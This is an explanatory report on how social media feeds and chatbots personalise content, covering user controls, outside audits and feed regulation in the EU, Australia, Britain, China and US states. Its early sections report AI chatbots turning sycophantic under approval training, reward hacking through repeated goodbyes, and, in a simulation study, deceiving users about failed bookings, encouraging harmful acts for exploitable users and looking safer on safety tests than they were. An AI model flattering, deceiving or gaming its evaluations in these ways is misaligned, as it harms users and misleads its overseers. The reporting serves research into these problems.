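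OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up, like a click in a feed, records a user's reaction at the time and is weak evidence of whether the advice turned out well.

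OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much the ratings contributed. An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of approval better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users of Meta's assistant attach to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts:

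| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often react to a warm goodbye with a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, sometimes in several replies in a row. This is reward hacking, the problem that Netflix tried to limit when it trained GenPage. The chatbot also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert judgments, so it doesn't show directly that users got less help.

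In simulations, training on approval led to worse behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users. The model learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from background details and behaved normally with everyone else, so average scores could easily hide the problem. The simulated users were much easier to exploit than most people, so the study shows that approval training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is.

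### Where personalisation helps

Personal information can also make a chatbot more likely to challenge its user. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) asked nine models questions with and without a description of an invented user. Another model then compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means no difference.

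When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. For example, a chatbot that knows a user is blunt might sympathise with a complaint about touchy colleagues and then ask how the user's emails sound to them. In debates, however, the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl think a model acts more like an adviser when giving personal advice and more like a peer in a debate, and that personal details strengthen whichever role it has taken.

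They also ran ten-round debates in which one model played the user. The other model abandoned its position more often when the user's arguments drew on supposed personal experience, but not significantly more often when it was given a description of the user.

Kelley and Riedl found no consistent change in how models assigned blame in moral dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. This is possibly because they paired descriptions with questions at random and did not instruct the models to personalise, whereas Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people and told the models to personalise. The random pairing resembles the Meta study's mismatched profiles, which also had little effect.

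Results also differ between models, and a model that avoids flattering users in one test may not do so in another. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in the students' study, but the later GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2 to 20.5 on PRISK's sycophancy score when it had both a profile and notes.

Much useful personalisation doesn't require a chatbot to mirror the user's opinions. For example, it can remember a nut allergy or explain a statistical test in simpler terms to a beginner.

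### Remedies researchers have tested

Wang and colleagues tried asking models to consider whether the profile and notes were necessary before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores changed as follows:

| PRISK score | No personal information | Profile and notes | With the relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | 99.4 | 21.5 | 81.0 |
| Useful-item recall | 71.3 | 22.1 | 36.3 |
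| Sycophancy | 55.1 | 0.4 | 21.0 |

The check removed most of the irrelevant details but did much less to reduce narrowing and sycophancy. For example, a model can avoid mentioning a user's age and still suggest only the options it associates with that age.

Hu and colleagues tested five ways to filter or compress memories after retrieval. The stronger methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but often made the chatbot up to 8.5% worse at recalling things it should have remembered. The gentler methods preserved recall but improved scores by at most 6.7%. No method brought a model with memory close to the score of the same model without memory.

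Attempts to fix these problems during training have also had mixed results. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's results on safety tests, so the model could have looked safer than it was. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. At Meta, giving hearts a small weight avoided the repeated goodbyes but made the chatbot somewhat less helpful.

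After its failed update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good. Jain and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could check itself by comparing its personalised answer with the one it would give without context. They haven't tested this as a remedy, and in their experiment even the answers without context sided with the user in 30% to 73% of cases.

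## Controls given to users

Someone who is tired of a chatbot's camping suggestions can tell it to stop. Feeds have usually offered cruder ways to object, such as a button beside a post, but since late 2025 several social media companies have let people edit the interests that software has inferred for them, or make requests in ordinary words. A control's possible effects depend on where in the ranking process it applies. Some controls remove posts regardless of their score, some change the predictions or the scores, and a few replace the ranking method.

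### Feedback on a single post

Facebook launched "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Tapping "Show less" temporarily lowered the ranking score of the post and similar ones, according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. People tap these buttons much less often than they like posts, so Meta's engineers had to train a model to predict preferences from fewer data points (Meta, 2022).

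The effect of tapping "not interested" depends on how far the model generalises from it. For example, Dana might dismiss a car crash video in a feed that uses X's August weights, where "not interested" has a weight of −43.2. Before she does, a second crash video scores 0.139 for her. If her tap raises the model's estimate of the chance that she would dismiss the second video from 0.2% to 1%, that video's score drops to −0.21 and it disappears from her feed. If the estimate rises only to 0.25%, the score drops to 0.117 and she may well see it.

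The model also has to infer what she disliked, which might have been crashes, the account that posted the video or the music. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that, since October 2026, Facebook may ask a follow-up question after someone taps either button, and that people can answer in their own words.

Other controls work as fixed rules. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian hiding suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain words such as "steak". People can also turn off all suggested posts for 30 days. These rules are predictable but crude. The word filter would hide a recipe for cauliflower steak and let through a barbecue video without a caption.

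### Tests of YouTube's buttons

In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones:

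| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The dispute was therefore partly about what the controls are for. Someone who rejects one video about a diet may want to see no more diet videos or only to avoid that one.

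"Not interested", the weakest control in Mozilla's study, worked very well in a later test. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, 2024) used automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic, which made the topic more common on its homepage, and then repeatedly used one method to remove it. "Not interested" was the most effective method, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. Neither watching the videos nor trying to remove the topic had much effect on the recommendations that appear next to a video.

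The automated accounts had short histories and pressed the same button persistently. Mozilla's volunteers had real viewing histories, often years long, and rejected videos on whatever subjects annoyed them. The button may therefore be good at removing a new, narrow interest after repeated use but poor at removing an old one after one or two presses. YouTube could also have changed its software between the tests.

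### Editing a list of interests

Topic controls let people correct a general inference about their interests without waiting for an unwanted post to appear. TikTok's Manage Topics tool, launched in 2024, has sliders for broad subjects such as sport, travel and current affairs, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article. In 2025, TikTok added filters that also catch related words, so filtering out "remodeling" also filters out "renovation". The sliders make a subject more or less common, but Trattner points out that TikTok says they don't eliminate it.

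Instagram's Your Algorithm shows each person their own list of inferred interests, whereas TikTok's categories are the same for everyone, as Search Engine Land noted when Instagram's tool was new. Instagram introduced the tool for Reels in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and the Explore page in June 2026. Changing the list now affects all three, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*.

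Language models made these individual lists possible. Instagram has long represented posts as embeddings, but nobody could read them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explained in an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* that a language model can look at a cluster of posts and describe it in words, such as "men's fashion". People can then see the label and remove it. But the label may not match what the ranking model uses. For example, a cluster labelled "men's fashion" might consist mostly of posts about one actor, and someone who likes the actor but not clothes might remove it by mistake.

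Mosseri argued for the tool by saying that people had lost influence over their feeds. They used to determine what they saw by choosing whom to follow, but feeds now consist mostly of posts from accounts they never chose. He also thinks giving users more say is in the company's interest.

### Asking in ordinary words

Facebook's version of Your Algorithm launched on 13 October 2026 and covers the main feed and Reels. People can add topics to their list, remove them, or type a description of what they want. In a statement quoted in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026), Meta called it "an algorithm you can actually talk to" and said that recommendations adapt within the same session. According to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026), the system gives a newly added interest extra weight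 for a limited period. This helps with the cold start problem that a new topic creates.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, has had two user controls since 2026. The first, Dear Algo, launched in February in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the feed changes for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Meta's examples are a fan asking for more basketball posts during a live game and a viewer avoiding posts about a television show they haven't caught up on. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds.

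Threads rejects some requests, mainly those for content it doesn't allow or recommend and those on subjects with too few posts. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that posts shown because of a request carry a note explaining why they appear.

Few people would want to ask publicly for fewer posts about miscarriage. The second tool, Your Algo, launched on 16 June and lets people make private requests that last one, three or seven days.

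Hayes also said that people's engagement with lots of the content they requested should teach the main algorithm to keep showing it. Requests for more and requests for less may therefore have different lasting effects. A week of extra baseball gives the system many new reactions to baseball posts, but a week with less stressful news gives it few reactions to that news, so its old estimate of the user's interest in stressful news may be nearly unchanged when the request expires.

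### When a request and later behaviour conflict

Trattner reports that Meta says it combines people's instructions with existing signals. People's behaviour can therefore outweigh an instruction that is still in force.

Suppose a feed ranks items by a score based on the reader's behaviour, then adjusts that score for any requests the reader has made. A reader asks for fewer disaster videos, and the software subtracts 0.3 from the score of each one. A typical disaster video drops from 0.6 to 0.3, below a local news report at 0.4. A week later there is an earthquake, and the reader watches six videos about it. The behaviour score for a typical disaster video rises to 0.8, or 0.5 after the subtraction. Disaster videos rank above local news again, although the reader never withdrew the request.

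When a user asks for fewer earthquake videos but keeps watching them, the argument for following the request is that it was deliberate. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the request comes from the user's reflective self and the watching from the impulsive self. If watching can cancel the request, the control fails the people who most need it, such as someone who is trying to stop watching gambling videos but keeps watching them.

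But requests can be wrong or out of date. A man who asks for no more football after his team is relegated may have forgotten the request by August. If the software follows it strictly, it never shows him football and so can't detect that he has changed his mind. People also describe their wishes badly. "Less politics" might mean fewer party arguments, fewer stories about elections or no news of any kind.

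When a man has asked a feed for less football, some of his later actions are better evidence than others that he has changed his mind. Searching for his club and following its account are deliberate, but he may watch a goal that the feed started playing just because he was slow to scroll. A system could let searches and follows override his request and ignore views of videos that played automatically.

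Trattner proposes that when a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, that choice should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Someone who pauses a topic for a month would know that reading one related article won't end the pause. A softer "show less" setting could adapt to behaviour. He also wants auditors to check whether excluded topics return early, which the two YouTube studies didn't test over long periods.

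Resets avoid the conflict by discarding what the service has learned, both the correct inferences and the mistakes. After someone resets Instagram's recommendations, the service personalises again from their later interactions, so the same habits can rebuild the same profile. The accounts they follow also stay unless they choose to unfollow them. In the experiment on X, the accounts people followed seemed to preserve the algorithm's influence after they had switched it off, so a reset could leave much of that influence in place.

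### What readers did with sliders

Giving users more control could break up filter bubbles or help people build them. Liu and colleagues tested this on 102 Americans in late 2021, using their political news recommender. All had voted in 2020 and passed a short test of political knowledge. Half could only vote articles up or down, or skip them. The other half could also open a page that showed what the system was recommending to them, with two sliders for each of eleven topics.

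One slider showed the average political stance on a topic among the top 200 articles, and the other showed the topic's share of those articles. If a reader moved the abortion slider towards the centre, the software searched for a profile that would produce the requested average, then reranked the articles. The page with the sliders opened automatically after every five articles, and after three down-votes in a row, so readers couldn't easily ignore it. Each session lasted until the reader had cast 30 votes, which took about an hour.

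The researchers measured extremeness by ignoring the sign of each article's stance, so both −2 and +2 count as 2, and averaging over the top 200. They divided readers into thirds by how extreme their recommendations were at the start:

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change with voting only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.01 |
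| All readers | −0.20 | −0.08 |

Readers who started with fairly or very partisan news used the sliders to move away from it, while those who started with moderate news moved slightly towards it. The researchers suggest that people may have a preferred level of partisanship. The rise in the first row could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the fall among comparable readers without sliders. Each third had only about 17 readers per group. None of the differences between the two groups would meet the stricter threshold the researchers calculated to allow for multiple tests.

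On a scale from 0 to 1, political diversity fell by 0.17 in the group with sliders and 0.16 in the group without. These declines are much more certain. Diversity was measured as entropy across the five stances, so it can fall even as news becomes less extreme. A list divided equally among the five stances has an extremeness of 1.2 and the highest possible diversity. If a reader moves every slider to the centre and gets only neutral articles, both figures drop to 0. The sliders set a single average for each topic and gave readers no way to ask for both sides of a debate.

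One result suggested that sliders helped preserve diversity. Among readers who started with a moderately diverse selection, diversity fell by 0.12 with sliders and 0.27 without them, a difference that was only just significant.

After the session, both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives. The researchers then showed the voting-only group a chart of the stances of the articles they had received, and their agreement dropped substantially. Readers with sliders had seen similar information throughout the session but still thought their news was diverse. A plain chart of what someone has already read may therefore reveal a bubble better than controls do. The slider group felt that they had learned more about how news recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less, possibly because it demanded more effort or because they had tried articles they disagreed with.

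### Choosing another ranking

All these controls adjust a ranking that the company designed. A chronological feed replaces that ranking, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. A writer at The Markup, who had repeatedly used "Don't recommend channel" to clear objectionable videos from a son's YouTube page, suggested giving users a menu of recommenders, perhaps including one curated by a favourite chess channel.

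Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has offered something like this since 2023. Anyone can run a custom feed on their own server, choosing both the candidate posts and their order. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests a list of post identifiers from that server, fetches the posts, removes any that the user has blocked or muted, and displays the rest in the order given. One feed might show only posts about birds, while another might rank posts from the whole network by a formula its author has published.

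Middleware is software from independent providers that sits between a platform and its users and ranks or filters what they see. Francis Fukuyama, Barak Richman and Ashish Goel argued for it in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021. They were more concerned with the power of a few companies over political debate than with any particular ranking. If users could choose among many providers, no single owner could decide what everyone sees.

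Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, supported the idea but pointed out several practical problems the same year. Providers would have to process enormous numbers of posts quickly, find a way to earn money and pay for moderation in many languages. Privacy is an even harder problem, because a provider has to read a friend's private post to rank it for a user, and the friend never agreed to that. Bluesky largely avoids this problem because its posts are public.

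The browser extensions that researchers used to re-rank posts on X are a limited form of middleware that needs no permission from the platform. But they can only reorder posts that X has already selected.

### Who uses the controls

In a survey of 300 American YouTube users by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% (a little under half of all respondents) had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. On the film site MovieLens, Michael Ekstrand and colleagues let people switch between recommendation algorithms and found that 25% tried the feature (*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, 2015). Most of them switched a few times and then settled on one.

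These figures probably overstate general use of controls. MovieLens attracts people who enjoy rating films, and the YouTube survey counted anyone who had ever pressed the button. More elaborate tools take more effort to use. On X, where switching to the chronological feed takes one tap, 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment were using it before the experiment began.

The main argument for concentrating on defaults is that few people use controls. If 5% of people adjust a control and each becomes 10 points more satisfied on a 100-point scale, average satisfaction rises by half a point. A change to the default that makes everyone 1 point more satisfied raises the average by twice as much, and it reaches people who don't know the settings exist. Trattner, who wants stronger controls, accepts that they can't replace safe defaults. Controls also do little about effects on other people. If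 Dana filters out angry posts, her feed improves, but authors still gain from writing them as long as most readers keep the default.

Somebody has to choose the default, and the company that does may profit from longer sessions. Even a well-meaning designer can't find one setting that suits everyone. In the news experiment, some readers wanted less partisan articles and others may have wanted more partisan ones, so a default that moved everybody to the centre would have overruled the second group. A default that overrules some users might be right for children or for dangerous content, but it is harder to defend for adults' political reading.

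A company could also use the choices of people who adjust their settings to improve the default for everyone else. If most people who discover a "fewer angry posts" option turn it on and keep it on, many who never found it might want it too. But people who search through settings may be unusually annoyed with their feeds. The company could check whether users in general want the option by offering it to a random sample and seeing how many accept.

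## Transparency, audits and legal duties

When a company tests a new default on some of its users, outsiders usually can't see the results or even learn that the test took place. Lawmakers have therefore begun to require companies to disclose how their recommenders work, assess the harm they could do, and offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits or interests.

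### What each kind of disclosure can reveal

If a sixteen-year-old's feed fills with dieting videos, the app may explain that she is seeing a particular video because she watched similar ones. That could help her correct the feed, but she can't check the explanation or learn from it whether other girls have the same problem.

Published code might show that every second of viewing raises a video's score, but it wouldn't show how long the model predicts a particular user will watch a dieting video, because the model learned to make that prediction from data.

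Researchers with access to the company's records could count how many girls her age had similar feeds and check whether the change usually began with a search or a recommendation. They would still have to work out what the girls would have watched without the recommendations.

Outside auditors test a recommendation system without relying on the company's description of it. Researchers might open a test account as a 16-year-old girl, linger on dieting videos and count what kinds of videos the feed shows next. They would learn what the feed shows that account, but not why, or how many real girls use the feed that way.

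### What X published and what it held back

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, so its releases are the best test of how much code can reveal. The January 2026 release left out the weights, the training data and the trained model. X withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget, though it had published such weights in 2023. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said nobody could use it for auditing or oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said researchers had the code but not the model they would need to run the algorithm.

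The model matters more now than it did in 2023, because X uses it for more of the ranking. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that a political slant no longer has to appear in the code. If one side's posts provoke more replies, a model trained on replies can learn to favour that side without any instruction to do so. Wiedemann believes this has happened at X and benefits the populist right. Nobody could confirm or refute this from the January code.

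Dana's feed shows how much ranking depends on the model. The post about parking charges ranked above the heron photo because the model gave her a 4% chance of replying to it. If a model trained on different data put that chance at 1%, the parking post's score would drop from 0.139 to −0.011 and the heron photo would rank first, even though the code and the weights would be the same.

In August, X added the weights, its filters and the model's configuration to its published code, making the code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. X also introduced a page called "Under the Hood", where people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file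 showing whether X has applied any labels to their account or posts. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether it limits their reach.

This answered the complaint about the weights, and the new page may help authors who suspect that X has hidden their posts. But the additions X announced did not include the training data, and the small model it has released can't reproduce the live model's predictions for a particular reader. Publishing code also doesn't prove that X runs the same code on its servers.

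### How outsiders audit a feed

Researchers can use test accounts, also called sock puppets, to run controlled comparisons. If two accounts differ only in what they watch, any consistent difference between their feeds must come from their viewing. But scripts don't behave like people, and one that always clicks the top recommendation may end up at content that few people would reach.

Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem by giving test accounts on YouTube the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept copying the person's choices, while others used fixed rules to choose from YouTube's recommendations. Viewing was less partisan on the accounts that followed recommendations, especially when the person had watched a lot of partisan videos. Those people's own choices seem to have done more than the recommender to keep their viewing partisan.

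An audit that finds no harmful videos may have been too short. If 0.5% of the videos in a feed are harmful and each video is an independent draw, an audit of 100 videos has a 61% chance of finding none, compared with less than 1% for an audit of 1,000.

Volunteers can instead donate data from their own feeds, usually through a browser extension. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) collected such data from 1,181 Americans and found that most viewing of extremist and similar YouTube channels came from a small group who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment. These people typically subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites, and YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else. Donated data show what real people see, but volunteers may not be typical, and the results soon go out of date.

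Researchers can also run experiments on volunteers, as they did on X, but some of the best comparisons need data that only companies hold. From 2016, Twitter kept a random group of users on a chronological feed, and outsiders wouldn't have known who was in it. In a 2022 paper, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, compared this group with users of the ranked feed. They found that ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in six of the seven countries they studied, but they couldn't explain why.

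### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires companies to disclose several kinds of information and to act on the risks they find. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most other online services since February 2024.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers all online platforms except those run by small firms. A platform that recommends content must set out in its terms, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender, meaning the criteria that matter most and the reasons for their relative importance. It must also describe any options users have for changing them. If it offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily at any time. The article doesn't require a platform to publish the weight it gives each criterion or to offer more than one ranking.

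Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option for each of their recommenders that isn't based on profiling. This option doesn't have to be chronological. When TikTok introduced its version in 2023, it said that people who turned off personalisation would see videos that were popular in their area and around the world. Because such a feed selects videos by popularity rather than personal taste, it can't put anyone in a filter bubble of their own, but people in the same area see much the same videos.

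Articles 34 and 35 apply whatever users choose. Article 34 requires the same large companies to assess, at least once a year, how their services could contribute to "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must consider the part their recommenders play. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, which can include changing the recommender. They must also pay for an independent audit every year.

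Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Those who meet certain conditions can ask a large platform directly for public data, such as posts and view counts. For non-public data, a researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the application and sends the platform a formal request. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the platform can object if a request threatens security or trade secrets. This second route opened only in October 2025. In principle, researchers could use it to request the results of a company's own experiments, such as Twitter's comparison with a chronological feed.

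### Enforcement in Europe

In December 2025, the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. It penalised X for selling blue ticks without a meaningful identity check, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted public data. The fine concerned transparency rather than how X ranks posts, but in January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation of X to cover its recommender.

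Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, took Meta to court over the right to a feed without profiling. It complained that Facebook and Instagram made this feed hard to find and kept returning people to the profiled one. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it in place once someone had chosen it. The order came from fast-track proceedings and covered users in the Netherlands. Meta could still make the profiled feed the default and keep collecting data, and the court didn't examine whether the ranking harmed anyone.

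In November 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok that dealt more directly with ranking. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's objection that the software "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This is the familiar problem with implicit feedback, since someone may keep watching weight-loss videos because they are distressed. TikTok disputes the findings.

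The Commission argues that TikTok didn't adequately assess the risk of these "rabbit holes" or take effective measures against them. It doesn't have to prove that the feed made anybody ill, which would be harder, so a final decision against TikTok wouldn't settle how much harm the feed does. The experiments that found little effect from slanted recommendations don't help TikTok much, because they measured adults' political views rather than the mental health of vulnerable people.

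The Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design in February and the protection of minors in July, according to AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026). MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission also objected to addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, including personalised recommendations. A further finding against Meta on 3 December concerns scam advertisements. After a preliminary finding, the company can inspect the file and reply, a board of national regulators gives its view, and the Commission can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

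### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Like Articles 34 and 35, it makes companies assess and reduce risks. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that companies must do this assessment in writing every year. But the Act's scope is narrower. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, analysed the draft and found little sign that it would cover risks to democracy, elections or freedom of expression.

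Under the part of the plan called "My Feed, My Way", platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, according to the government's announcement (Albanese and Wells, *My feed, My Way*). Users over 16 can choose personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out* (2026) presents this as a way to opt out, whereas the campaigners who wanted opt-in feeds consider it consistent with their approach. The arrangement differs from both because the app asks every user to choose.

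The difference matters because many people ignore settings. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 20 would choose a following feed, 30 would choose recommendations and 50 would make no choice. Then 80 will get recommendations if people have to opt out, but only 30 will if they have to opt in. If the app asks everybody, the result depends on what it does with the 50 who don't answer, which the government's announcement didn't specify.

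Australia's online safety vote hasn't changed any app yet. The wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition, and users' choice of feed also depends on rules the government is still consulting on, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) let the minister decide which services had to provide which controls, and included a scheme to give approved researchers access to data.

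GeekRadar points out that choosing a following feed determines which accounts supply the posts, but not their order. Unless the rules prohibit it, a platform could show first the friend's post it expects to provoke a reply.

### Britain, China and American states

Teach Us Consent, the group behind the Australian campaign, is now asking the UK government for opt-in feeds. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that 90% of the 1,966 British adults in a survey commissioned by the group were worried about algorithms recommending content that harms children's mental health. This doesn't show that people would give up their own recommendations. The government replied that it was introducing a social media ban for under-16s. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already requires some services to keep harmful material out of children's recommendations, but it has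 no equivalent of Article 38 for adults.

Since March 2022, China's rules on algorithmic recommendation have required providers to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Providers must also let people choose or delete the labels the software uses to describe them, and explain the basic principles of their algorithms. On paper, this goes further than the DSA, because the duties aren't limited to the largest platforms. But the same rules require providers to promote "mainstream values", and users can't remove that government influence by turning off personalisation. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state.

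US states have concentrated on minors. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars companies from giving minors feeds based on their personal data without a parent's consent. Until the end of 2026, this applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, the law as passed requires companies to establish users' ages. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it stand, including the rules on feeds, but blocked a provision on hiding like counts. The court held that whether such feed rules are constitutional could depend on how each company's algorithm works, and Google, Meta and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November.

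New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules for implementing it. A draft of the rules came out in September 2025.

The American cases depend on whether a ranking is the company's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects a platform's choices when it compiles a feed by its own standards. It did not decide whether that protection extends to algorithms that respond solely to how users behave online. Engagement ranking is hard to classify under this distinction. At X, for example, the predictions come from users' behaviour, but the company chooses how to weight them.

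### Whether people use the choice

A right to switch off profiling changes little if few people use it. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). In the same article, Lisa Harrison, a media lecturer at Flinders University, said the government had given Australians a switch, but whether anyone would use it was a separate question.

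Actual use could be lower than one in five, because some people who want the option won't find it or will forget it. It could also be higher if the app asks them directly. Australia's notification may produce better evidence than any survey if platforms must publish the results and separately record how many people ignored the question.

Even if few people used the right, it would still be worth something to those who want it. But like other controls, it does little about effects on everyone else, which is a reason to also have duties like those in Articles 34 and 35. Another objection to relying on a switch, quoted by the science news service Scimex (2026), is that peers, online communities and people's own choices also lead to harm.

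Outside audits have so far produced more usable evidence than published code. Campaigners' figures on who was shown job adverts led to the Dutch and French rulings, and outsiders tested YouTube's feedback buttons. But an audit of a feed can be out of date within months. Regular access to data would help keep audits current, though the DSA's process for granting access to non-public data is too new to judge.

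### Privacy, gaming and free speech

Rules meant to protect people from profiling can require companies to collect more personal data. To keep certain feeds from minors, a company has to find out which users are minors, which can mean checking adults' ages too. As with middleware, donated feeds can expose posts by friends who never agreed to share them. The right to another feed also offers limited privacy protection. An expert in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* points out that a platform can keep collecting data and profiling people who have turned off the recommended feed.

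Transparency can also help people manipulate the ranking. Since August, anyone has been able to see that X gives a high weight to copying a link, so a spammer might run accounts that copy one another's links to try to mislead the model. After the January release, one post on how to benefit from the algorithm got more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could have drawn such conclusions from what X had published. Secrecy doesn't prevent manipulation, since people can still experiment with their own posts. Giving vetted researchers access to the live model would avoid much of the problem, but everyone else would have to trust them.

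Companies can game audits. If TikTok knew that auditors always used new accounts that lingered on dieting videos, it could fix the feeds of accounts like these and leave older accounts as they were. The audit would then be misleading, like a benchmark that researchers have tuned their models to. Auditors can make this harder by varying their methods and keeping some secret.

Free-speech objections apply much more to duties to reduce harm than to letting users choose their feed. Angus Taylor, Australia's opposition leader, called the new law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The US ambassador objected that vaguely defined harms and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

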